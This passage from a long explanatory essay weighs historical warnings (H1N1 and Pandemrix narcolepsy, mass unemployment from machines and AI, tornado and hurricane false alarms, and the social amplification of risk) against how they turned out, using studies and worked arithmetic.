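The warning that H1N1 would spread around the world proved correct. Fears that it would kill on the scale of the 1957 or 1918 pandemics were exaggerated, but critics also exaggerated when they claimed it was no worse than ordinary influenza. Simonsen's team found that the vaccine arrived too late to make a difference in 2009, so vaccination does not explain the low death toll.

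### Narcolepsy

In August 2010 doctors in Sweden and Finland reported an unusual number of children with narcolepsy, a lifelong disorder that causes sudden attacks of sleep. Most had received Pandemrix, GlaxoSmithKline's vaccine for the pandemic. In Finland, vaccinated people aged 4 to 19 were about 13 times as likely to develop narcolepsy as unvaccinated people, an extra risk of about one in 16,000. Studies in England and several other countries also found an increased risk.

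Publicity may have led doctors to diagnose vaccinated children sooner, but it is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Nearly all the patients had a gene variant already known to make narcolepsy more likely. Some research suggests that the influenza virus itself can trigger the disorder, so the vaccine may have prevented a few cases as well as causing many more.

As in 1976, ordinary trials could not have found the problem. At a risk of one in 16,000, researchers would have had to vaccinate about 48,000 children to have a 95% chance of seeing even one extra case. Finland had 44 confirmed deaths from the virus, about one person in 120,000. For a healthy Finnish child, the vaccine may therefore have been more dangerous than the virus, though nobody could have known this when the injections began.

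### Errors of reassurance and errors of alarm

The mistake about swine flu in 1976 came to light within months, while the one about BSE took years. Influenza makes people ill within days, so a few quiet months were strong evidence that the Fort Dix virus had gone. Variant CJD takes about a decade to make people ill. When Gummer offered his daughter a burger in 1990, nobody had the information to justify his confidence. The absence of human cases was almost worthless as evidence, because there would probably have been none yet even if BSE was infecting thousands of people.

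Southwood's committee made a defensible guess in 1989 from the evidence it had, although it should have explained how weak that evidence was. The offal ban was a good decision even on the committee's own estimate, since it cost little and the possible harm was very large. The reassurances after May 1990 were unreasonable. Officials could have kept beef on sale and told people that the risk was probably small, that nobody could be sure, and that the offal ban therefore mattered.

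The WHO followed its published rules when it declared a pandemic in 2009. In early summer, governments had good reason to order vaccine before they knew how deadly the virus was. Their avoidable mistake was signing contracts they could not easily reduce. Britain could cancel its order with the manufacturer Baxter, but its contract with GlaxoSmithKline had no break clause, so it had to negotiate its way out after the danger had passed.

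## Employment statistics: recurring fears of mass unemployment from machines

Doctors knew within a year roughly how deadly the 2009 influenza was. Warnings about machines and jobs take much longer to check, because a new machine may spread for decades while wars, recessions and fashions also change what people do for a living.

These warnings often merge the claim that machines will leave too little work for people overall with the claim that machines will harm particular workers for a long time, even if everybody else gains. A country can have full employment while its former weavers never earn a decent wage again, so good national figures can refute the first claim without refuting the second.

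### How a machine destroys and creates jobs

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish three effects of automation. The displacement effect is the loss of work to machines. The productivity effect is the extra demand for workers when lower costs lead people to buy more. The new-task effect is the demand for workers created by new kinds of work.

Suppose an insurer has 100 clerks, who each process 1,000 claims a year, and new software lets each of them process 2,000. Insurance becomes cheaper, more people buy it, and claims rise from 100,000 to 140,000. The insurer also hires 35 people to investigate fraud the software misses.

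| Stage | Calculation | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 100,000 / 1,000 | 100 |
| Displacement alone | 100,000 / 2,000 | 50 |
| With the productivity effect | 140,000 / 2,000 | 70 |
| With new tasks | 70 + 35 | 105 |

Employment ends up higher than before, but 30 clerks have lost their jobs, and the insurer may prefer to hire other people as investigators. If the insurer hired only 10 investigators, it would employ 80 people, fewer than before, and the country would need new jobs elsewhere to make up the difference.

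### The Luddites and the handloom weavers

Between 1811 and 1816, English textile workers who claimed to follow a mythical "Ned Ludd" smashed knitting frames, shearing machines and power looms. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812. The Luddites objected to employers who used machines and untrained workers to cut pay and make shoddy goods. Economists now use "Luddite fallacy" for the broader belief that machines reduce total employment.

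Handloom weavers suffered most. In Bolton, their weekly earnings fell from about 14 shillings in 1815 to less than 6 around 1830, while prices fell much less. The number of handloom weavers in Britain's cotton trade fell from about 240,000 in the 1820s to fewer than 50,000 by 1850. Cotton factories employed some 330,000 people by then, but many were women and children, and few were former handloom weavers.

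Machines were only part of the reason weavers' pay fell. It had already dropped a long way by 1813, when Britain had only about 2,400 power looms, because the work was easy to learn and too many people had taken it up. By 1833 there were about 100,000 power looms, and they ended any hope of a recovery.

Other workers also waited a long time for their share of the gains. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that British output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. Wages grew much faster after that. The Luddites' warning about their own trades proved correct, but the claim later writers attached to their name, that machines would leave most people without work, was unfounded.

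### The Depression and the telephone operators

In 1930 John Maynard Keynes popularised the term "technological unemployment" for the job losses that occur when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought it would be temporary. American unemployment reached about 25% in 1933, and a group of engineers called the technocrats argued that machines had made the old economy unworkable.

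The Second World War tested this explanation. American unemployment fell below 2% in 1943, although factories had better machines than in 1929. Millions of people had joined the armed forces, but civilian employment also rose, from about 47 million in 1940 to 54 million in 1944. If machines had made these people unnecessary, government orders for ships and aircraft would not have put them back to work. The main problem had been a lack of spending, so the claim that machines had caused permanent mass unemployment was unfounded.

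Some workers did lose their jobs to machines in those years. Telephone operators, who connected calls by hand, were mostly young women, and the job was one of the most common for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the American network. Cities changed over to dial telephones in different years, each usually in a single night.

The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross used those dates as a natural experiment, comparing cities that had just changed over with cities that had not. Most of the operators' jobs disappeared. But young women who reached working age after the change were as likely to have a job as those in other cities, because they became typists, secretaries, waitresses and beauticians. Feigenbaum and Gross then traced individual operators from one census to the next. Ten years later, women who had been operators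 when their city changed over were less likely to be working than women who had been operators elsewhere, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

This is some of the best evidence that both halves of the argument can be true. Total employment recovered, even during the Depression, but the women who had lost their jobs did not. The evidence is less useful for forecasting, because an automatic switchboard could replace only one occupation, and offices and restaurants still needed people.

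### The Triple Revolution

In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with automatic machinery. The group argued that cybernation could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour. They said the government should guarantee everyone an income, because most people would no longer be able to earn a living.

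A national commission on automation, set up that year, reported in 1966 that output per hour had been growing by about 3% a year since the war, compared with about 2% before it. This was faster, but not the explosion that the memorandum described. The commission attributed unemployment to total spending, which had grown more slowly than necessary in the late 1950s. If output per hour rises 3% a year and the labour force grows 1.5%, spending has to grow by about 4.5% to keep everyone employed.

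The commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", but it still recommended public jobs and a minimum income for people who could not find or do other work.

Unemployment fell from 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969. The government had cut taxes and was spending heavily on the Vietnam War, but that does not make this an averted disaster. If the memorandum had been right, the extra spending would have increased machine output without creating many jobs. The United States now has more than twice as many workers as it did in 1964. The memorandum exaggerated the threat, most obviously how fast it would arrive.

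### What the 47% measured

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Newspapers often reported this as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

Frey and Osborne started with descriptions of 702 occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they picked 70 they felt sure about and marked each as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on nine characteristics that seemed hard to automate, including manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate the probability that each occupation could be automated. They classed occupations above 70% as high risk, and these employed 47% of American workers.

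The figure therefore described what computers might be technically able to do, "perhaps" within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many employers would find automation worthwhile, or how many new jobs would appear.

They also treated everyone in an occupation alike, but one bookkeeper may enter figures all day while another spends half her time advising clients. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a survey of what individual workers did and estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. A 2018 study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated 10% for the United States and an average of 14% across 32 countries.

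By 2023 about 161 million Americans had jobs, up from 144 million in 2013. The popular claim that nearly half of jobs would soon disappear was exaggerated. The original claim about what computers could do is unresolved. The lower estimates may also be unreliable, since they too were based on what people in the 2010s expected to be hard to automate. Language models have since become good at writing and other tasks that once seemed safe from automation.

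### Young workers since ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence on AI comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do, and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds rose about 10% in the three least exposed groups and fell about 11% in the two most exposed. The gap is

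(1.10 − 0.89) / 1.10 ≈ 19%

Young people's employment in exposed jobs was 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in other jobs, which does not mean it fell by 19%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms studied rose by about 6%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly get AI to do a task for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use AI to help them do the task themselves. We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing beginners.

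The result is weaker outside the ADP payroll data, which overrepresents large firms. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was about 13 percentage points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in a large national survey, where the margin of error included zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

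French data also suggest that the change is in hiring. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were ending too, and firms that used AI intensively had about the same total employment as other firms. If seven people leave a firm each year instead of ten, it needs three fewer hires to stay the same size, and three young applicants stay unemployed. Slower turnover could therefore explain part of the fall, though it would not by itself explain why the fall was larger in exposed occupations.

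Canada's figures fit the AI explanation less well. Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Between 2022 and 2026, the hiring rate for workers under 30 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in the jobs that AI could most easily take over. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the jobs it could most easily take over.

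The Bank of Canada was more worried, finding that unemployed people were having more trouble getting work in highly exposed occupations, though workers there were no more likely to lose or leave their jobs. The Logic reports that the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025. This is compatible with the less worrying finding because the Bank used an earlier starting point and looked at unemployed people's chances of finding work. Those chances can fall when more applicants compete for the same number of openings.

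### Interest rates and hiring cycles

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Iscenko and Millet (2026) point out that job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked that March and April and then fell sharply. They argue that employment declined later because firms had stopped replacing people who left.

This argument explains well how the decline began, but less well why it continued. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, after interest rates had come down. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates barely changed their estimate.

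The end of a pandemic boom is another possible cause. In Canada, the monthly hiring rate for coding jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9% between 2022 and 2026. It had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have hired too many people then. Among young Americans, employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, then fell about 30 points. The end of the boom can explain the first 13 points of that fall, but not the other 17.

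A general hiring slump also hurts beginners most, because they have no job to hold on to. *The Weakest Link*, a study of young Canadians, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in unemployment to weak hiring. Employers fill many exposed jobs with new graduates, so a slump would especially affect 22-year-olds in those jobs. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations that seldom require a degree.

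Education makes a bigger difference to their results. When they compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the estimated gap between those most and least exposed to AI fell from 18 percentage points to 9. Part of the original gap may reflect something else that hurt young graduates, such as poor teaching during the pandemic. Or the adjustment may hide part of AI's effect, since AI is best at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach.

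The effects of remote work are just as hard to separate from those of AI, because the jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs AI can help with. The economists Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that AI's apparent effect on junior hiring largely disappeared once they accounted for remote work, as HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* reports. In the ADP data, most of the effect remained. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements, so the results may differ because of the data, and neither is conclusive.

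### When companies blame AI

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs in the United States that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people a month that US employers have typically laid off or dismissed in recent years.

The count could be too low because it leaves out firms that quietly stop hiring, which is where the payroll data show the change. It could also be too high, since a company that blames AI may sound more modern than one that admits to weak sales, and the French Treasury notes that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for other reasons. A separate American count of planned job cuts that employers blamed on AI fell from 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable over those months, so these totals depend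 heavily on a few large announcements and on which explanation companies prefer.

Goldman also estimates that construction jobs linked to data centres are 319,000 above trend. These jobs do not offset the layoffs, because a laid-off copywriter is unlikely to become an electrician and the work ends when the data centre is built.

### The tasks left for people

Employment recovered after earlier waves of automation because people could still do things that machines could not. Automatic looms needed people to tend them, and offices still needed typists after switchboards became automatic. Horses had no other work to move into when engines took over nearly everything they were useful for, so the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

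In the insurance example, the 35 new jobs existed only because software could not investigate fraud. If it could, the insurer would need 70 workers. If the software could also process claims without any clerks, the insurer would need no workers, however many customers it had. Economists reply that people would still find work as long as there were too few machines to do everything. That is probably true, but if a machine can do a job for $2 an hour, employers have little reason to pay a person more than that. People may also prefer a human nurse or teacher, though nobody knows how many jobs that would support.

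The range of tasks that only people can do has shrunk quickly. In October 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects, such as animations and architectural drawings, at least as well as a professional. At the time, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

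Someone still has to find the client, work out what the client wants and notice when the result is bad, so a score of 41.3% does not mean that AI can replace 41.3% of freelancers. AT&T took two decades to automate just over half of its network, which gave young women time to choose other work. If AI learns new tasks as fast as employers invent them, the new-task effect could be much weaker than in the past.

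Whether AI will cause mass unemployment is unresolved, and so is whether it has already harmed young workers, although the evidence for the second claim is much stronger. Goldman estimates that AI could displace one in 11 workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The lack of mass layoffs so far is only mildly reassuring, because Goldman also finds that companies have usually delayed automation layoffs until downturns. If they do so again, most of the losses will come in the next recession, when it will be even harder to tell what caused them.

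## Experiments and surveys: how people respond to warnings

Economists may have to wait for the next recession to learn whether AI is replacing workers, but the public has to decide now how seriously to take warnings that it is. Commentators often say that false alarms teach people to ignore the next warning, that officials get no thanks for preventing a disaster, and that the media exaggerate risks. Most research on false alarms is about storms, because weather services issue warnings often and people soon find out whether a warning was right.

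### Shocks, salt and false alarms

In the cry-wolf effect, false alarms weaken people's response to later warnings. The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied it in experiments described in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers to expect an electric shock and gave them a series of warnings as the time approached. When he cancelled the shock and later announced another, they showed weaker physical signs of fear the second time. In some experiments they had three minutes to protect themselves, and most of those who did acted right after the first warning.

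Breznitz's volunteers could not check the threat, whereas someone who hears a tornado siren can look out of the window or turn on the television. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, gave students a more realistic task, managing a town's roads in a computer game lasting 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving them unsalted cost $5,000 if the temperature fell to freezing. By the cost-loss rule, the students should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

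A computer aid advised the students, and the researchers set it to recommend salt at a different probability for each group. The temperature fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights. The table uses figures from *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), the dissertation that describes the experiment in full.

| Chance of freezing at which the aid recommended salt | Recommendations | False alarms | Missed freezes | Cost of always following the advice |
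|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $70,000 |

Raising the threshold from 20% to 40% avoids 21 false alarms but adds nine missed freezes, and a missed freeze costs five times as much as salting. Only a better forecast could reduce both kinds of error at once.

The students with the most false alarms made the worst decisions. Their choices had an expected cost of $1,084 a night, the same as those of students who had a temperature forecast but no advice. The expected cost was $1,050 with the threshold at 20% and $1,033 at 30%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice helped more. At the 20% threshold, it cut the expected cost from $1,050 to $991, nearly halfway to the best possible result of $920, and students followed the advice more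 often.

The experiment covered only a narrow range of false alarm rates, from 53% to 68% of the recommendations in each group. Changing the threshold also changed the quality of the advice, so students who ignored the aid that missed 11 freezes may have been responding sensibly to bad advice.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American tornado forecasters began to require stronger evidence before issuing a warning, although their skill had not changed. They gave fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes and left people less time to take cover.

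### Tornado warnings

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that nobody confirms a tornado in the warned area during the warning. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) looked for a cry-wolf effect by comparing tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 across regions with different shares of false alarms. After adjusting for factors such as the tornado's strength and how early the warning came, they found that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the share was one standard deviation higher.

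They also found that false alarms and late warnings mattered about equally, so forecasters could not expect to save lives just by changing the threshold for issuing warnings. But casualty records do not show who took shelter. Regions with many false alarms may have differed in other ways, such as how many homes had a basement.

Two later surveys asked people how they had responded to warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 people within about a month of 17 storms. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, questioned about 4,000 people online in the south-eastern United States. Both teams compared the answers with the official false-alarm ratio in each person's county and with the person's own impression of how common false alarms were.

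| | Trainor and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Warning people were asked about | One in the past few weeks | A past one, at any distance |
| Odds of acting when the actual ratio is 10 points higher | 18% lower | 3% to 6% higher, compatible with no effect |
| Odds of acting when the perceived ratio is 10 points higher | No clear difference | 8% higher |

The odds are the chance that a person acts divided by the chance that they do not. If 70% of people would normally act on a warning, an 18% fall in the odds lowers this to about 66%. Trainor and colleagues found a larger effect on taking shelter. If as many people would normally shelter as do nothing, a ratio 10 points higher would leave about 38 people sheltering for every 62 doing nothing.

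Across the surveys, people had little idea of the actual false alarm ratio. In the south-east it averaged about 88%, but residents' average guess was 39%, and their guesses barely correlated with the figure for their own county. One reason is that people define "false alarm" differently. When Trainor's team asked for a definition, 41% of people described a reasonable warning that did not come true. Another 35% described a warning issued without good cause, and people who count only those warnings will remember few false alarms.

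The disagreement about the actual false-alarm ratio is harder to explain. The effect Trainor's team found is too large for the later survey's margin of error. Their 804 interviews came from only 17 places, which gave them about 17 false-alarm ratios to compare, so a few unusual storms could have produced the result. Only 11% of the households they tried gave an interview. The later survey covered far more counties, but the average county had received only about 13 tornado warnings in five years. A ratio based on so few warnings depends partly on chance, which tends to hide a real effect. Respondents also had to remember warnings that might have been years old.

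People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act, a result Lim and colleagues call counterintuitive. But acting on warnings may be what makes false alarms seem common. A family that goes down to the basement at every warning will remember the wasted trips better than a family that stays on the sofa.

These studies make a cry-wolf effect for tornado warnings plausible, but they do not establish its size. They give little support to the idea that the public stops listening altogether, since many people still took cover even in the counties with the worst false-alarm records.

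### Hurricanes, bushfires and longer memories

Leaving home for a hurricane is much more disruptive than going down to the basement, so one might expect false alarms to do more damage. In *Crying Wolf*, Dow (1998) describes a survey she and Susan Cutter conducted after two hurricanes in 1996. The governor of South Carolina ordered people off the coast for Hurricane Bertha and again, two months later, for Hurricane Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. Less than two weeks after Fran, interviewers questioned 271 residents of Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach outside shops.

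Of these residents, 42% had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha and 60% for Hurricane Fran. About a fifth said they would not leave for another hurricane, but only a few of them blamed false alarms. More thought their homes were safe. Fran was the stronger storm, so the rise does not prove that the first false alarm had no effect. Even more people might have left for Fran without it.

Only 6% to 8% of residents named the governor's office as their most reliable source, compared with 15% to 18% for the Weather Channel. Dow concluded that officials had lost credibility, although she had no interviews from before Bertha for comparison. People may have kept evacuating because they could follow the storm themselves.

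Bushfire CRC's *Risk perception and warning fatigue* describes research by Brenda Mackie on Australian bushfires. She found that people weary of warnings paid less attention to them, but their weariness was greatest at the start of the fire season and fell as the season went on. If each uneventful warning wore people down, their weariness should have risen.

These results may not apply to warnings about new technologies. A weather service warns of the same hazard repeatedly, so people can learn how reliable its warnings are. Warnings about technology come from different people, concern different hazards and may be decades apart. A parent who threw away apple juice during the Alar scare might have trusted the next food warning less, but storm surveys can't show whether this happened.

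Discounting a warning is not always a mistake. If a source has been wrong three times out of four, its next warning implies roughly a 25% chance of harm. That risk easily justifies spending half an hour in a basement, but it may not justify giving up a valuable crop.

### Near misses

For South Carolina, Hurricane Fran was both a false alarm and a near miss, an event that could have ended in disaster but did not because of luck. After the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley began studying how people learn from near misses. Foam had broken off the fuel tank on many earlier shuttle flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to accept it.

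In an experiment published in 2008, people, including NASA staff, judged the manager of an unmanned space mission who had cut corners before the launch. In one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third it survived a serious fault only because the spacecraft happened to be facing the right way. In another example of outcome bias, people rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the ordinary success, and much lower after the failure.

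In another of their experiments, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive through a dust storm that might wreck it. All of them knew the probability of damage, but some also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Those participants were much more likely to drive on, although they already knew the odds and so had no good reason to be less cautious. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the same probability felt less dangerous to them.

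With their colleague Matthew Cronin, they later found that near misses make people complacent unless they can see how close the disaster came. They asked people to imagine living in the path of a hurricane after earlier storms had spared their home. People who read only that nothing had happened became less willing to protect themselves. If they also read that a tree had crushed a neighbour's car, and that someone could easily have been in it, the effect disappeared or reversed. This difference may be why Dupuy expected near misses to keep nuclear powers careful, while NASA's managers grew used to falling foam.

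### Do voters reward prevention?

The best-known evidence that people give no credit for prevention comes from American elections. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra published a study of presidential voting in more than 3,000 counties between 1988 and 2004. They compared changes in the vote for the president's party with changes in federal spending on disaster relief and on disaster preparedness. They found that the president's party gained votes where relief spending rose, but found no such gain where preparedness spending rose.

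They also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Yet the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and only about $200 million on preparedness. The $15 figure is uncertain, because a few enormous disasters account for much of the damage, and counties that received preparedness money may have differed from the rest. But even a much lower return would be excellent. The National Institute of Building Sciences, using engineering models instead of election-year data, later estimated that federal grants to reduce disaster damage save about $6 for every dollar spent.

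Healy and Malhotra's finding is good evidence for Tabarrok's claim that politicians gain more from handling emergencies than from avoiding them. It is weaker evidence for the preparedness paradox, because they measured votes, not beliefs about danger. Households know when they receive a relief cheque, but voters may fail to reward their county for improving its drains because few of them have heard about the work.

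The near-miss experiments show that a harmless outcome can make a known risk feel smaller, but in those experiments luck rather than preparation prevented the harm. A direct test of the paradox would describe the same danger and the same harmless outcome to everyone, tell only some people that an expensive repair had been made in between, and ask everyone how serious the danger had been. If people ignored the repair, they would be making the mistake that the paradox describes.

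There are historical examples of the behaviour, such as Sri Lanka's decision to stop most of its spraying when malaria had almost gone. They do not show why it happens, since a government may know that a danger is real and still want to save money. The paradox as a whole therefore has weaker support than its two parts, which are that people grow complacent when nothing bad happens and that politicians get little reward for prevention.

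### How society enlarges or shrinks a risk

Public concern about a hazard often has little to do with how many people it kills. In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues, including the psychologist Paul Slovic, proposed a framework to explain why. They borrowed the idea of amplification from electronics, where a device receives a signal and passes it on stronger or weaker. Social amplification makes a hazard seem larger than it does in technical assessments, and attenuation makes it seem smaller.

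The process starts with an event, which may be an accident or just a new report. Information about it forms signals, which pass through "stations" such as scientists, journalists, officials, campaign groups and friends. Each station selects some of the information, interprets it and passes it on. People then change their behaviour, and the consequences spread from the victims to their town or the company responsible, and eventually to whole industries. A consequence such as a lawsuit or a new law can also become a signal and start the process again.

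| Step | Goiânia radiation accident | Radon in homes |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Scavengers break open an abandoned radiotherapy machine | Tests find a natural radioactive gas in houses |
| Signals | A glowing blue powder, and four deaths within weeks | An invisible gas, and lung cancers that no doctor can trace to it |
| Stations | Dramatic television coverage, and crowds at a screening centre | Official leaflets, little news, and owners who may prefer not to know |
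| Ripple effects | Boycotts of the region's goods and people | Few tests and few repairs |

In September 1987, a scrap dealer in the Brazilian city of Goiânia bought parts of a machine that contained caesium-137 and shared the glowing powder with his family and friends. Four people died and 249 had detectable contamination. About 112,000 people queued for screening. Of the first 60,000, some 5,000 had symptoms that resembled radiation sickness, such as rashes or vomiting, but none of those 5,000 was contaminated. Fear seems to have been enough to cause their symptoms, as with people who feel ill near phone masts.

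The effects spread far beyond the few contaminated sites. The wholesale value of the state's farm produce fell by about half, hotels elsewhere in Brazil turned away people from Goiânia, and some pilots refused to fly with them on board. Some of this was reasonable. A shopper in São Paulo could not tell whether a bag of rice was contaminated, and could buy rice from another state at almost no extra cost. But when thousands of people take small precautions like this, they can ruin farmers whose crops are safe.

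People have responded less to radon than they did to Alar, although radon's estimated toll is far higher. Radon seeps out of soil and rock and collects indoors, and the EPA estimates that it causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States, mostly among people who have smoked. That estimate depends on a dose-response model, but studies of people's homes also support it. The EPA's final potency estimate for Alar implied roughly 80 cancers a year. Parents poured away apple juice within days of a television programme about Alar, but most American homeowners have never bought a $20 kit, or used any other test, to check for radon.

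An episode in New Jersey suggests that people respond to the source of a hazard as well as its size. In 1986 residents of Vernon fiercely opposed a state plan to bring soil contaminated with industrial radium waste to a local quarry. Radium gives off radon, and many houses in the north of the state already contained enough natural radon to pose a greater risk than the soil would have. Officials struggled to interest homeowners there in testing. Unlike the soil, the natural radon involved no culprit to blame or government plan to oppose.

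### Tests of the framework

Two striking cases cannot show how often amplification happens. In 1992 Ortwin Renn and colleagues, several of whom had helped devise the framework, compared 128 hazard events in the United States. For each event, they gathered data on deaths, injuries, the number of people exposed and press coverage, and collected ratings of how the public saw the risk and how society had responded.

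Public concern and the social consequences depended more on how many people had been exposed than on how many had been hurt. A chemical leak that reaches thousands of people and kills nobody can have larger consequences than an accident that kills several workers. Press coverage and public perceptions also helped explain the economic and political effects, beyond what the physical damage explained. These findings support the framework's main idea, but they are correlations, so heavy coverage may cause alarm or journalists may be covering what already alarms people. It is also reasonable to worry about exposure when the harm may take decades to appear.

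In 2015, Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues tested how information about a risk changes as people pass it on. They gave the first person in each ten-person chain articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a disputed antibacterial chemical used in soap and toothpaste. That person talked about it with the second, who talked to the third, and so on. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and different chains ended up with different stories. People tended to keep the points that fitted what they already thought, so the chains preserved opinions about the risk better than facts. In computer simulations based on these results, small initial leanings grew into strong ones.

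The arithmetic of retelling shows how a slight bias can grow. Suppose a story starts with ten alarming points and ten reassuring ones, and each person repeats 70% of the alarming points but only 50% of the reassuring ones. After five retellings, the average numbers left are

10 × 0.7^5 ≈ 1.7 alarming points

10 × 0.5^5 ≈ 0.3 reassuring points

The story began balanced, but its alarming content now outweighs its reassuring content by more than five to one, although nobody invented anything. In 2018 Robert Jagiello and Thomas Hills found a similar drift in written messages. The first person in each chain read balanced articles and wrote a message to the next person, who then wrote a new message for the person after that. The messages became more negative along the chain, especially when the subject was nuclear power. Showing people the original balanced information again did little to correct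 this. But these experiments leave out reporters, scientists and officials, some of whom check the facts and correct errors.

### Does amplification assume a true risk?

Some scholars objected to the framework from the start. Calling public concern "amplified" seems to assume that experts know the true risk and everyone else has distorted it. Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, worried that officials would treat public concern as something to suppress. The anthropologist Steve Rayner thought the electronic metaphor made people look like passive receivers, when they argue about what counts as a danger and whom to trust.

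Kasperson and his colleagues replied that they did not regard technical assessments as complete. An estimate of deaths leaves out things the public may reasonably care about, such as whether people chose the risk and whether those in charge are competent. They also pointed out that attenuation was half of the framework, so officials cannot use the framework to justify assuming that the public always overreacts.

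Mad cow disease shows why the objection matters. Worried shoppers in the early 1990s had amplified the risk by the standard of the official assessment, but they were right. Saying that society has amplified a hazard therefore means only that two judgments of the risk differ, and either could be closer to the truth.

Critics also complain that the framework predicts little, because it can account for any reaction afterwards. If the public panics, the stations are said to have amplified the signal, and if the public shrugs, they are said to have attenuated it. Kasperson and his colleagues answered that they had offered a way to organise research, not a theory that makes predictions of its own. That defence is fair, and the retelling experiments show that researchers can draw testable claims from the framework. But because it makes no predictions of its own, nobody can use it alone to dismiss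 a warning. Rumours about 5G masts and fears about British beef both spread through newspapers, campaigners and worried friends. It took physics to refute the 5G rumours, and the fears about beef were confirmed only when patients developed a new brain disease.

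## What collections of past alarms show

The way an alarm spreads is a poor guide to whether it is right, so several researchers have collected old alarms and counted how many proved true. A reliable count would give people a base rate for judging new warnings. But the share of true alarms in these collections ranges from zero to 100%, because the researchers chose their cases differently and disagreed about what makes an alarm false.

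### Mazur's 31 warnings

In the 1970s, a team led by Edward Lawless identified more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology had alarmed part of the American public. The team studied 45 of them in detail. They wanted a representative set but did not follow strict selection rules, and they left out routine accidents and workplace dangers.

In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur (2004) examined 31 of these controversies from 1948 to 1971 to see how the warnings had turned out. According to Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004), they included thalidomide, asbestos, X-rays and the flavour enhancer MSG. Because Mazur chose old cases, scientists had had about 30 years to settle the facts. He judged 18 of the warnings (58%) valid and 13 mistaken.

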